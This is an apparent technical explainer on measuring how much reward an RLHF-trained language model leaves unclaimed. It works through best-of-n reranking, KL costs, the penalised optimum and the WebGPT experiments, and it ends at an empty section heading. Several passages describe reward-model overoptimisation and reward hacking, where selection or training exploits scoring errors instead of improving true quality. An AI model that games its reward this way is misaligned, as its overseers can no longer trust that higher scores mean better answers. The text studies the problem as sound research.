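# Measuring how much reward an RLHF policy leaves unclaimed, by reranking or searching over its samples

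## What residual reward headroom is and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score well under that second model. Residual reward headroom is a rough measure of how far the finished language model is from fully optimising this training target. To measure it, one samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts the average score of a single answer from the highest score in the sample. A large gap means the model sometimes writes answers that score far better than its typical ones.

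### RLHF in three steps

Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic pipeline into three steps. The pipeline starts with a pretrained language model, which can only continue a piece of text. Developers fine-tune it on prompts paired with good answers until it responds to questions in the expected format. Reinforcement learning starts from this supervised model and keeps the model being trained close to it, so the supervised model also serves as the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here it is the language model, treated as a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y to a prompt x.

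The second step produces the reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They took the supervised model, added an output layer that returns a single number r(x, y), and trained it so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B equals σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Rewards on this scale are logits. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that about 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 predicts about 88%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that comparisons determine only differences in reward. A single reward, such as 1.8, therefore means nothing on its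 own, because adding the same constant to every answer's reward for a prompt changes no prediction.

Then comes reinforcement learning itself. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Stiennon and colleagues did not maximise the bare score. They maximised

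R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence from the reference policy, a measure in nats of how far one distribution has moved from another. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the term. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model learned to judge.

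This procedure does not guarantee that the finished policy writes the answers its reward model scores highest. Training shifts probability towards higher-scoring answers in small steps, on a limited set of prompts, while the penalty opposes the shift, and developers stop training at some point. The reward model is normally not used after training, and it scores only complete answers, whereas the policy writes token by token. The trained policy is still a distribution over answers, so the same prompt can yield an answer that scores 0.2 on one draw and 1.8 on the next.

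### The definition

Best-of-n reranking uses the reward model again at inference time. It draws n independent answers y_1, …, y_n to a prompt x and returns the one with the largest r(x, y_k), in the notation of Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat best-of-n sampling, rejection sampling and reranking as the same thing, while Lambert uses "rejection sampling" to mean fine-tuning a model on the selected answers. Here, best-of-n reranking means selection without further training.

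Residual reward headroom at sample budget n is then

H_n = average over prompts of { E[max(r(x, y_1), …, r(x, y_n))] − E[r(x, y)] },

with every answer drawn from the trained policy. H_1 is zero, and H_n can neither be negative nor fall as n grows (how fast it rises is a matter for a later section). Because the subtraction takes place within each prompt, the arbitrary constants in the reward cancel.

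Doubling every reward doubles H_n, so values from two reward models are comparable only when both models use a common scale. To achieve this, Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model so that the starting policy's average reward was 0, then rescaled the learned rewards to fit a held-out set of labels.

H_n also depends on the sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens the policy's distribution, so a reported H_n is incomplete without it. Stiennon and colleagues used temperature 0 for their final human evaluations. At that setting the model always takes the most probable token, so every draw is the same answer and H_n is zero by construction. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) sampled at 0.8 for WebGPT, a question-answering system that searches the web.

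The temperature case also shows a limit of the definition. H_n measures how far the best draws rise above the average draw, but it doesn't measure how high that average is. A policy that always returned the same mediocre answer would have no headroom, even though it optimises its reward poorly, so H_n should be reported with the mean reward.

### Estimating it from samples

To estimate the best-of-n reward, Nakano and colleagues draw N answers once, with N at least as large as n, and average the maximum reward over every possible subset of size n. Gao and colleagues later adopted this estimator. It is better than the obvious method of repeatedly drawing n answers and recording the maximum, which is wasteful because each batch yields only one number and a new value of n requires new batches.

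Listing the subsets is unnecessary. Sort the rewards from lowest to highest as r_(1), …, r_(N). The answer at rank i is the best in a subset exactly when the other n − 1 members come from the i − 1 answers below it, and there are C(i−1, n−1) ways to choose them, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Dividing by the C(N, n) subsets in total gives

estimated best-of-n reward = sum over i from n to N of [C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)] × r_(i).

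Each subset is a fair sample of n answers, so the average over subsets is unbiased. When n = 1, every answer has weight 1/N and the estimate is the ordinary mean, so the same N answers can be used to estimate both terms of H_n.

Suppose four answers to a prompt have rewards 0.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.8. The columns show the weight that each answer receives.

| Reward | One sample | Best of 2 | Best of 3 | Best of 4 |
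|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Estimated reward** | 1.00 | 1.42 | 1.63 | 1.80 |
| **Estimated H_n** | 0 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

If the rewards are logits, a headroom of 0.80 means the reward model predicts that people would prefer the best of four answers to a typical single answer about 69% of the time, since σ(0.80) ≈ 0.69. This conversion is approximate. Comparing the best answer's reward, 1.8, with each of the four rewards separately and averaging the four probabilities gives 68%. Conversely, a measured preference rate p corresponds to a reward gap of log[p/(1 − p)], which is useful because several of the experiments report human preferences but no rewards.

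The last column uses a single maximum per prompt, because there is only one subset when n equals N. One unusually high-scoring answer can therefore determine the result for that prompt. Drawing several times more answers than the largest n of interest reduces this noise, as does averaging over many prompts.

A win rate scored by the reward model cannot replace H_n, because it doesn't measure how much higher the best-of-n reward is. This win rate is how often the best of n answers gets a higher reward than one fresh answer from the same policy. All n + 1 answers are drawn the same way, so if there are no ties, each is equally likely to have the highest reward. The fresh answer therefore wins with probability 1/(n + 1), and the best of n wins with probability n/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound in general. For n = 4 and no ties, the win rate is 80% whether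 the policy's answers differ by a hundredth of a point or by ten points.

### What reranking costs in KL divergence

Reranking changes the distribution of answers, and we can measure how far it moves the policy in nats, the same unit used for the training penalty. Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula log n − (n−1)/n for this shift in a footnote, and many later papers treated it as an exact equality.

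Each possible answer to a prompt has a position u in the ranking by reward, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, scaled so that u is uniformly distributed for a single draw. The maximum of n draws lies below u with probability u^n, so reranking multiplies the probability of answers near u by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence of the reranked distribution from the policy is the average logarithm of that multiplier over the selected answers, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the maximum of n draws, the average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. This is 0.19 nats for n = 2, 0.64 for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

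The calculation treats u as continuous, which in effect assumes that the same answer never turns up twice. Language models do repeat answers, and Beirami and colleagues prove that the expression is in general only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, with rewards 0 and 1. Best-of-n reranking returns the better output with probability 1 − 2^(−n), so the KL divergence from the original model never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. They also show that if no single answer has probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n−1)δ. This bound is usually small for long free-form answers and moderate n, but may not be for short answers or for a policy that training has narrowed to a few stock responses. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language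 Models*, proves the upper bound under weaker assumptions and shows that equality holds when each answer has its own reward and the rewards are continuously distributed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) still treats the expression as the exact KL divergence, using it to convert KL divergences of 0 to 5 nats into values of n from 1 to 405.

Mroueh also uses the bound to derive a limit on the reward gained. If the policy's rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, reranking gains at most σ√(2[log n − (n−1)/n]), or about 1.13σ for n = 4. Mroueh states this for the reference policy, but the argument works for whichever policy supplies the samples. For a trained policy, it limits H_n and shows that headroom depends on how much the rewards of the policy's own answers vary.

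Best-of-64 sampling from a trained policy π has a KL divergence of at most 3.17 nats from π. Its divergence from the reference policy π_ref is its divergence from π plus the average of log(π/π_ref) over the selected answers. That average may differ from π's own KL divergence from π_ref, because the selected answers are not typical samples from π.

KL divergence also doesn't give a fair comparison of how hard two methods have optimised. Stiennon and colleagues found that human judges rated best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average reward as similar in quality, although the PPO policy had moved further from the supervised model. Gao and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence than reranking did. They warn against using KL divergence to compare optimisation across methods, because a policy can drift in ways that don't affect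 reward.

### Two policies, with and without reranking

H_n measures how much reward the trained policy leaves unclaimed, but not how much was available to begin with. The informative experiments therefore sample from both the reference policy and the trained policy, and compare one answer with the best of n for each. Nakano and colleagues used this design, drawing 4, 16 or 64 answers from either their supervised model or their reinforcement-learning model.

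| | One sample | Best of n |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference policy** | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| **Trained policy** | 0.9 | 1.5 |

In the top row, reranking adds 1.2 to the reference policy's reward. This is the headroom before reinforcement learning, the gain available from selecting answers with the reward model alone. In the bottom row, reranking adds 0.6 to the trained policy's reward, and this gain is H_n. In the left column, training adds 0.9 to the reward of a single answer, which is the ordinary measure of whether RLHF worked. In the right column, training adds only 0.3 when both policies are reranked.

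The four differences are not independent. Headroom fell by 0.6 between the rows (from 1.2 to 0.6), and the benefit of training fell by the same 0.6 between the columns (from 0.9 to 0.3). The two drops always match because the total gain from training and reranking is the same whichever is counted first. So whenever training shrinks the headroom, it also adds less reward for someone who reranks than for someone who doesn't.

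"Reinforcement learning adds little on top of best-of-n" describes the right column and does not imply that H_n is small. If the trained policy's best-of-n reward had been 1.2 instead of 1.5, the gain in the right column would have been zero, but H_n would still have been 0.3. The right column can also be negative. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) starts from the observation that training against automatically checkable rewards lowers best-of-n quality at large n.

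Another common comparison runs along the diagonal, between the reference policy's best of n and the trained policy's single answers. Gao and colleagues use it throughout. It shows which method reaches the higher reward, but it gives no information about H_n because it doesn't rerank the trained policy's answers.

### Three readings of a positive H_n

If the experiment is clean and H_n is well above zero, there are at least three explanations, with very different implications for whoever trained the model.

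The most natural explanation is that training missed reward it could have captured. PPO only approximately solves its optimisation problem, and it may have stopped early, run with badly chosen settings, or learned behaviour that generalises poorly to new prompts. A subtler possibility is that the reward model works well for reranking but poorly for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n reranking, yet can lead to worse results in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report a similar gap in practice with *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models. Scores on the benchmark correlate strongly with best-of-n results, but training can suffer significantly if the reward model and the policy descend from different base models. In such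 cases the policy can reach the reward, and a different training run might have captured it.

Another explanation is that the KL penalty leaves some reward unclaimed even when training works as intended. The objective is reward minus β times the KL divergence. Making a high-scoring but rare answer common increases that divergence, and past some point the added penalty exceeds the added reward. Even a policy that solves the objective exactly still spreads its probability over answers with different rewards, so reranking its samples raises the score. Stiennon and colleagues report that lowering β gives PPO policies a higher average reward, which means that a stricter penalty had been limiting it. Best-of-n reranking applies no KL penalty when it selects, so it can collect reward that the policy was right to leave under its own objective. Gao and colleagues set the explicit penalty to zero in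 most of their runs, so this explanation largely doesn't apply there, though PPO still limits how fast the policy can change.

The extra reward may also not be worth having. A reward model's score is true quality plus some error, and picking the highest of n scores favours answers whose error happens to be positive. With enough selection, this becomes overoptimisation, where the score rises while true quality stalls or falls. In an experiment from the Bayesian reward-modelling paper mentioned above, three reward models picked from the same pools of answers, and a fourth, treated as the truth, scored the picks. Of the three, the standard reward model gave its own picks the highest scores, but the fourth model rated those picks lowest. The concern is greater for a trained policy, because reinforcement learning has already optimised for the same errors that reranking then selects for.

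The same estimator gives a partial check on this last explanation. Nakano and colleagues sort the answers by the original reward model, but the weighted sum uses rewards from a separate validation model trained on different comparisons. Suppose the validation model scores the four answers from the worked example, in the same order, 0.4, 1.0, 0.8 and 1.3. The original model still selects the last answer, but the headroom at n = 4 drops from 0.80 to 1.3 − 0.875, or about 0.43, so nearly half of the apparent headroom was specific to the original reward model.

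Nakano and colleagues state two limits of this check. The validation model predicted human preference well for n up to 64, but they expected it to become too optimistic for larger n, because selection eventually exploits its errors too. They also consider it reliable only when no reinforcement learning against a reward model has taken place. The policy whose headroom is being measured has had that training, so human comparisons are a safer way to estimate H_n.

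## How much headroom a perfectly trained policy still shows

A perfectly trained policy, one that solves its penalised objective exactly, still has some headroom, sometimes at least as much as the reference policy. H_n should therefore be compared with a benchmark that depends on β and the reference policy's reward distribution, rather than with zero.

### The penalised optimum

Take one prompt x and let the policy be any probability distribution over answers. It should maximise

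Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

with probabilities that sum to 1. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's answers during decoding, solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

r(x, y) − β(log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Only the reward and the log-ratio vary from answer to answer, so the log-ratio must equal r(x, y)/β plus a constant. Exponentiating gives the penalised optimum,

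π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

The normalising constant Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The objective is strictly concave when β > 0, so there is no other maximum.

Under this formula, if answer A scores one point more than answer B and β = 0.5, the odds of A over B are exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, times higher under π* than under the reference policy. B becomes rarer relative to A, but every answer that the reference policy can produce keeps some probability. Unless all of these answers have the same reward, the best of n draws from π* has a higher expected reward than a single draw for every n above 1, so H_n is positive at the optimum.

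### Three reward distributions

That headroom depends on the shape of the reward distribution. To get the optimal policy's reward distribution, we multiply the reference policy's density at each reward r by exp(r/β), then normalize. We can do this exactly for three simple distributions.

| Rewards under the reference policy | β | Mean reward, reference → optimum | KL cost (nats) | H_n, reference → optimum |
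|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.5 | 0 → 2 | 2.00 | n = 16: 1.77 → 1.77 |
| Right or wrong (1 or 0), 20% right | 0.5 | 0.20 → 0.65 | 0.47 | n = 16: 0.77 → 0.35 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 2 | 1 → 2 | 0.31 | n = 4: 1.08 → 2.17 |

Multiplying a Gaussian with standard deviation σ by exp(r/β) raises its mean by σ²/β without changing its width. Here the mean rises by 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 2²/2 = 2 nats. Training leaves H_n unchanged because H_n depends only on how the rewards spread around their mean. Someone who measured only H_16 would therefore conclude that training had no effect, even though the trained policy is optimal for its objective.

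With right-or-wrong rewards, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) = 7.4. A 20% chance of being correct (odds of 1 to 4) becomes about 65% (1.85 to 1). The best of 16 draws is almost always correct, so H_16 is roughly the failure rate, which falls from 80% to 35%. The headroom shrinks because the reward has a ceiling.

The exponential distribution has a longer upper tail than the Gaussian. Its density e^(−r), multiplied by e^(r/2), becomes proportional to e^(−r/2), which has twice the mean and twice the spread, so H_4 doubles. Perfect training has made the policy look less optimised by this measure. (With β at or below 1 the sum for Z would diverge and there would be no optimum at all.)

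In all three cases, the optimal policy's mean reward rises with 1/β at a rate equal to the variance of its rewards. For Gaussian rewards, the variance stays at 1, so raising 1/β from 0 to 2 adds 2 to the mean. For exponential rewards, the variance grows as 1/β increases. For right-or-wrong rewards, it peaks at a 50% success rate and then shrinks.

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, found that the rewards of samples from their base model looked like a mixture of Gaussians, which makes the first row a reasonable guess for a real reward model. But the guess concerns answers that are rarely seen. In that row, the best of 16 draws from the optimum has an average reward of 3.77, which fewer than one in 10,000 reference samples reach. There are also finitely many answers of limited length, so some answer has the highest reward. As β approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the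 top-scoring answers and H_n approaches zero, but a practical β may be far too large for this to happen.

### A collapsed policy has no headroom

Low headroom can mislead too, because a policy that always gives the same mediocre answer has an H_n of zero. In the Gaussian example, suppose that answer has a reward of 0 and the reference policy gives it a probability of e^(−20), about two in a billion, which is not unusually low for a specific paragraph of text. The collapsed policy's KL divergence from the reference is 20 nats, so its objective is 0 − 0.5 × 20 = −10. The penalised optimum has an objective of 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 and a headroom of 1.77. Milder losses of diversity also lower H_n, which matters for interpreting WebGPT, where reranking a trained policy added little.

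H_n on its own therefore measures the distance to the best unpenalised reward reachable with n samples. This is useful for deciding whether to rerank, but it doesn't measure failure to optimise the training objective.

### The shortfall in the training objective

A different quantity does. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive it in a few lines. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Substituting this for the reward in the objective of any policy π gives

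E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The last KL divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise. The best attainable objective is thus β log Z(x), and after averaging over prompts

J(π*) − J(π) = β × average KL(π ‖ π*),

where J is the training objective. This difference is the shortfall. It is zero for a perfectly trained policy, whatever its headroom, and 11 for the collapsed policy above.

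The identity also shows how much reranking lowers the training objective of a policy that is already optimal. Best-of-16 selection moves the Gaussian optimum by log 16 − 15/16 = 1.84 nats, so the objective drops by 0.5 × 1.84 = 0.92, from 1.00 to 0.08, while the reward rises from 2.00 to 3.77. This drop matters in practice only if the KL penalty was protecting something valuable, such as fluency or accurate scoring.

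Half of the shortfall is easy to estimate. For each answer sampled from the trained policy, compute the penalised reward

q(y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

which needs only the reward score and the answer's log-probability under the two models. The average of q is J(π) for that prompt. At the optimum, q doesn't just have the right average. It is identical for every answer, because the log-ratio exactly offsets the reward.

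This gives a test that takes little compute and that H_n can't provide. Suppose β is 0.5, and take the four answers from the earlier example, with rewards 0.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.8 and an H_4 of 0.80. If the policy is optimal, the log-ratio of the best answer must exceed that of the worst by 1.6/0.5 = 3.2 nats, with the other two spaced in proportion to their rewards, and all the headroom comes from the penalty. If the four log-ratios are equal instead, training hasn't favoured the better answers over the worse ones. The shortfall is then 0.29, treating these four answers as the policy's whole distribution, but H_4 is still 0.80. When q varies only a little, the shortfall is approximately its variance divided by 2β.

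However, the test covers only answers that the policy still produces. A policy that has collapsed to a single answer passes trivially, because one answer has only one value of q. Detecting this failure requires an independent estimate of β log Z(x).

### Why the normalising constant is hard to estimate

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over answers from the reference policy, so the obvious estimate is the average over a sample of them. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses this estimate for tasks where each answer is right or wrong. It works well there because exp(r/β) takes only two values, which reduces the problem to estimating a success rate. In the example with 20% success, 100 samples give β log Z to within about 0.06.

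Z is much harder to estimate with graded rewards. In the Gaussian example, a 10% standard error in Z takes about 5,400 reference samples per prompt at β = 0.5 and about 890 million at β = 0.25. Nearly all of the average comes from very rare, very high rewards. A sample that misses them shows no sign of the error, and its estimate of β log Z can never exceed the highest reward drawn. At β = 0.1 the true value is 5, but the highest of 1,000 draws averages about 3.2. The estimate is therefore too low, and so is the shortfall computed from it, which can even be negative.

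*Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) describes the same difficulty for score-based generative models, where the number of samples needed may grow rapidly with the gap between the sampling and target distributions. Importance sampling addresses this by drawing samples from a distribution closer to the target and correcting with weights. The trained policy is a natural candidate, with weights exp(q/β), but its samples provide no information about answers it no longer gives. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, also note that the quality of such estimates depends on how closely the sampling distribution matches the target. Exact sums are feasible only in toy settings. Zhao and colleagues limited answers to two tokens to calculate the total probability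 of bad outputs, and even then they needed about 50,000 samples from a small model.

### Sampling the optimum as a yardstick

It is possible to draw samples from the penalised optimum without knowing Z. Faria and Smith do so with QAlign, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method that starts from one reference answer and repeatedly revises it:

1. Pick a random position in the current answer.
2. Keep the text before it and let the reference model write a new ending.
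3. Accept the new answer with probability min{1, exp[(r_new − r_old)/β] × (old length / new length)}. Otherwise, keep the old one.

Only ratios of probabilities enter the acceptance rule, so Z cancels. Run for long enough, the chain visits answers with the frequencies of π*.

A researcher could run the chain with the reference policy, reward model and β of a finished RLHF run, then compare its samples with the trained policy's on mean reward, KL divergence and H_n, using the same prompts. An H_16 of 1.7 would be unremarkable if samples from the optimum also gave 1.7 and the mean rewards agreed. The chains can also be used to estimate the missing constant, because log Z rises with 1/β at a rate equal to the optimum's mean reward. Running chains at several values of β gives that mean as a function of 1/β, and the area under the curve is log Z. In the Gaussian example, the mean rises in a straight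 line from 0 to 2 as 1/β goes from 0 to 2, so the area is 2 and β log Z is 1, as before.

Faria and Smith compared task accuracy instead. They took the supervised version of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and gave each method 1,024 samples per question. QAlign averaged 67.1% over five benchmarks, against 53.5% for best-of-n with the same reward model. A version trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model, reached 65.6% with voting over its samples. QAlign also chose its final answer by voting over the chain, and voting over plain supervised samples already gave 62.3%, so targeting the optimum explains only part of QAlign's lead over best-of-n. Faria and Smith chose β = 0.5 to make the chain accept about half of its proposals, rather than to match the DPO run, so we can't tell from these results how far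 the DPO model was from its own optimum.

The chain also has to run long enough to be an accurate yardstick. It starts from an ordinary reference answer, and each revision keeps everything before the chosen position, so the opening sentences change slowly. A short run would end somewhere between the reference policy and π*, which would tend to make the trained policy look better than it is.

Rejection sampling avoids this problem by drawing fresh reference answers and accepting each with probability exp[(r − r_max)/β], which yields exact samples from the optimum. With right-or-wrong rewards and 20% success, this takes about 3.2 draws per accepted answer. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* that it becomes infeasible when rewards range widely and β is small. Their method replaces the single maximum r_max with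 learned caps that depend on the unfinished output and that the scores may exceed with a small chosen probability. They prove a bound on the resulting error. On a two-dimensional toy problem, the method matched the alignment strength of rejection sampling with 12.5 times fewer queries. On LLaDA, a language model that generates text by diffusion, it needed 20–40% fewer queries than best-of-n for comparable results on fixed prompts.

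The learned caps depend on estimates of how well an unfinished output will turn out, using the exponential average that defines Z. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) studies sequential Monte Carlo, which needs the same quantity and works by extending many partial answers in parallel and reweighting them along the way. Computing the quantity exactly is intractable there too, so the difficulty of computing Z recurs for each partial answer.

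Some methods are unsuitable for measuring incomplete training because they assume that another training run was complete. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small preference-trained model can steer a large untrained one so that the pair samples from the large model's penalised optimum. The proof assumes that the small model has reached its own penalised optimum, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is hard to verify. That assumption may be acceptable when the goal is to produce good answers efficiently.

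Best-of-n samples from the reference policy are easier to produce than samples from the penalised optimum, but they can be a poor substitute. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that the KL divergence between best-of-n and the penalised optimum, divided by answer length, goes to zero as answers get longer. But the theorem lets n grow exponentially with length, and the total divergence need not vanish. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) cautions that best-of-n doesn't necessarily approximate the optimum at practical sample sizes. In the Gaussian example, the best of 27 reference samples has the same mean reward as the optimum, 2, but only about half the spread, so a benchmark built from it would set the expected headroom far too low.

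All of this assumes a fixed β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. They then have no single penalised optimum to compare with, so anyone reporting a shortfall has to say whether they used the final β or the one whose optimum has the target divergence. Even with a fixed β, a positive shortfall needn't result from poor optimisation. The formula for π* treats each prompt separately, while a language model uses one set of parameters for all of them, and Faria and Smith argue that this reduces accuracy on individual prompts.

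### Little spread, little training signal

Mroueh's limit on headroom assumed tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. For any distribution of rewards with standard deviation σ, H_n is at most σ(n−1)/√(2n−1), a looser limit that equals 2.7σ at n = 16. A prompt whose answers all score about the same therefore has almost no headroom.

The policy also learns very little from such a prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves this for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. The training time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least a constant times V^(−1/3), where V is the variance in reward among the initial policy's answers to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting V by a factor of eight doubles this minimum. When the variance is low, the gradient of the expected reward and the higher derivatives are all close to zero,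 so the gradient can't grow quickly during training. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, neither of which holds in practice.

The paper's experiments support this. A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained with several reward models, all rescaled to a common range. Reward variance under the initial policy ranged from 0.11 to 0.63. The reward model with the lowest variance ranked every pair correctly but gave them scores that were close together, and training with it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models. After one epoch, the correlation between variance and the gain in training reward was 0.98. With so few reward models the exact figure means little, but ranking them by variance gave the same order as ranking them by gain. The correlation with the gain in true reward was weaker, at 0.83, since a reward model can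 give answers widely different scores that are still wrong.

A low H_n can therefore come from a prompt on which the policy has learned nothing. If every sampled answer scores 0.1, reranking finds no better one and training has nothing to reinforce, even if a much better answer exists that the policy almost never produces. A high H_n indicates a signal for raising the reward, but training may have been right to stop using it, because at the penalised optimum the gradient of the KL penalty exactly cancels the reward gradient towards the policy's best answers.

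## WebGPT: reranking a trained policy added little

In WebGPT, an early experiment from 2021, Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI reranked samples from both a reference policy and a policy trained from it by reinforcement learning, using models from the GPT-3 family. They found that reinforcement learning plus reranking was little better than reranking alone. The preference rates they report still imply that the trained policy left a moderate amount of reward unclaimed, and most of their explanations for the result don't involve the policy being fully optimised.

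### Browsing, answering and training

WebGPT answers open-ended questions, mostly from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The model reads a text summary of the current web page and its own past actions, then writes one command, such as a Bing search, a click on a link or a quotation from the page. It repeats this until it stops browsing, then writes a paragraph-length answer from the passages it quoted. Each sample is a complete run of browsing and answering, so best-of-64 reranking requires 64 separate browsing sessions of up to 100 actions each.

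Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser, a step they call behaviour cloning. The cloned model served as the reference policy. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, trained the reward models on roughly 16,000 and kept the rest for evaluation. The judgements were noisy, with labellers agreeing with one another on 73% of comparisons.

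They then trained the cloned models with PPO. The reward was the reward model's score at the end of a session, minus a KL penalty at each token with β = 0.02. After each session they had the policy write 15 more answers from the same quoted passages, which roughly doubled sample efficiency. They stopped the 175-billion-parameter run after 18 PPO iterations, when the policy was about 12 nats from the cloned model. For reranking, they sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers from either the cloned model or the PPO-trained one.

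### The headroom implied by the preference rates

At the largest model size, people preferred the best of 64 answers from the cloned model to a single answer from it 68% of the time. They preferred a single answer from the RL model to one from the cloned model 58% of the time. When Nakano and colleagues reranked answers from both models, the RL model no longer had a clear advantage, though they show this comparison only as a bar chart without percentages. Their main system reranked 64 answers from the cloned model and used no reinforcement learning. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

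Converting the preference rates to reward gaps with log[p/(1 − p)] gives the following estimates, with the cloned model's single answers set to zero.

| 175-billion-parameter model | One sample | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cloned** | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| **RL** | 0.32 | about 0.75, if reranking makes the two equal |

The RL model's headroom is then about 0.43, which means that people would prefer its best-of-64 answer to one of its single answers about 61% of the time. This is well below the cloned model's 0.75 but more than the 0.32 that reinforcement learning added. Reranking therefore still appears to have been worthwhile for someone using the trained policy. Reinforcement learning added little for someone who was already reranking.

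The estimate of 0.43 depends on how often people preferred the reranked RL answers to the reranked cloned answers, a percentage Nakano and colleagues don't print. At 45%, the headroom would be 0.23, and at 55% it would be 0.63. It would be zero only at 39%, which would be a clear loss for the RL model, whereas they describe only a lack of benefit. The calculation also assumes that gaps from different comparisons add up, which may not be true of human judgements. Comparing the RL model's reranked answers directly with its single answers would have avoided both problems.

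### One reward model, exploited twice

Nakano and colleagues suggest that the combination disappoints because both steps optimise against the same reward model, which makes overoptimisation more likely.

If this is the reason, a small gain in human preference doesn't show that the policy had nearly maximised the reward model's score. Reranking might still raise that score a lot without improving the answers in ways people value. Human comparisons can't detect this, so a study would also have to report the reward model's score before and after reranking.

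Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. Nakano and colleagues considered their validation reward model a good predictor of human preference only for policies trained without reinforcement learning. If PPO had exploited only quirks of the training reward model, the validation model, which was trained on different comparisons, should have remained a good predictor. This restriction suggests that the two models shared errors, which is plausible because their training data came from the same collection effort.

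That data came mainly from cloned and reranked policies, which Nakano and colleagues offer as another reason why reranking worked better than reinforcement learning. The reward model had seen many answers like the cloned model's, but few from a policy trained with PPO. Best-of-64 reranking moves the cloned model by a KL divergence of at most 3.17 nats, compared with about 12 for the RL run. KL divergence is an imperfect way to compare the two methods, but the difference fits the explanation.

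A reward model trained on too few RL answers would also be bad at finding the best of them. It could miss good answers among the 64 samples, so the small headroom would reflect poor selection. One could test this by collecting new comparisons between the RL model's answers, retraining the reward model on them, and reranking the same samples. If humans then preferred the selected answers more often, the policy had been producing better answers than the old reward model could identify.

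At the two smaller sizes, PPO and reranking used slightly different reward models. Nakano and colleagues reranked with reward models whose parameters they had averaged over training, but a bug kept these averaged versions out of the RL runs. The averaged and unaveraged versions came from the same training run and the same comparisons, so the difference probably did little to prevent shared errors.

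### Less varied answers

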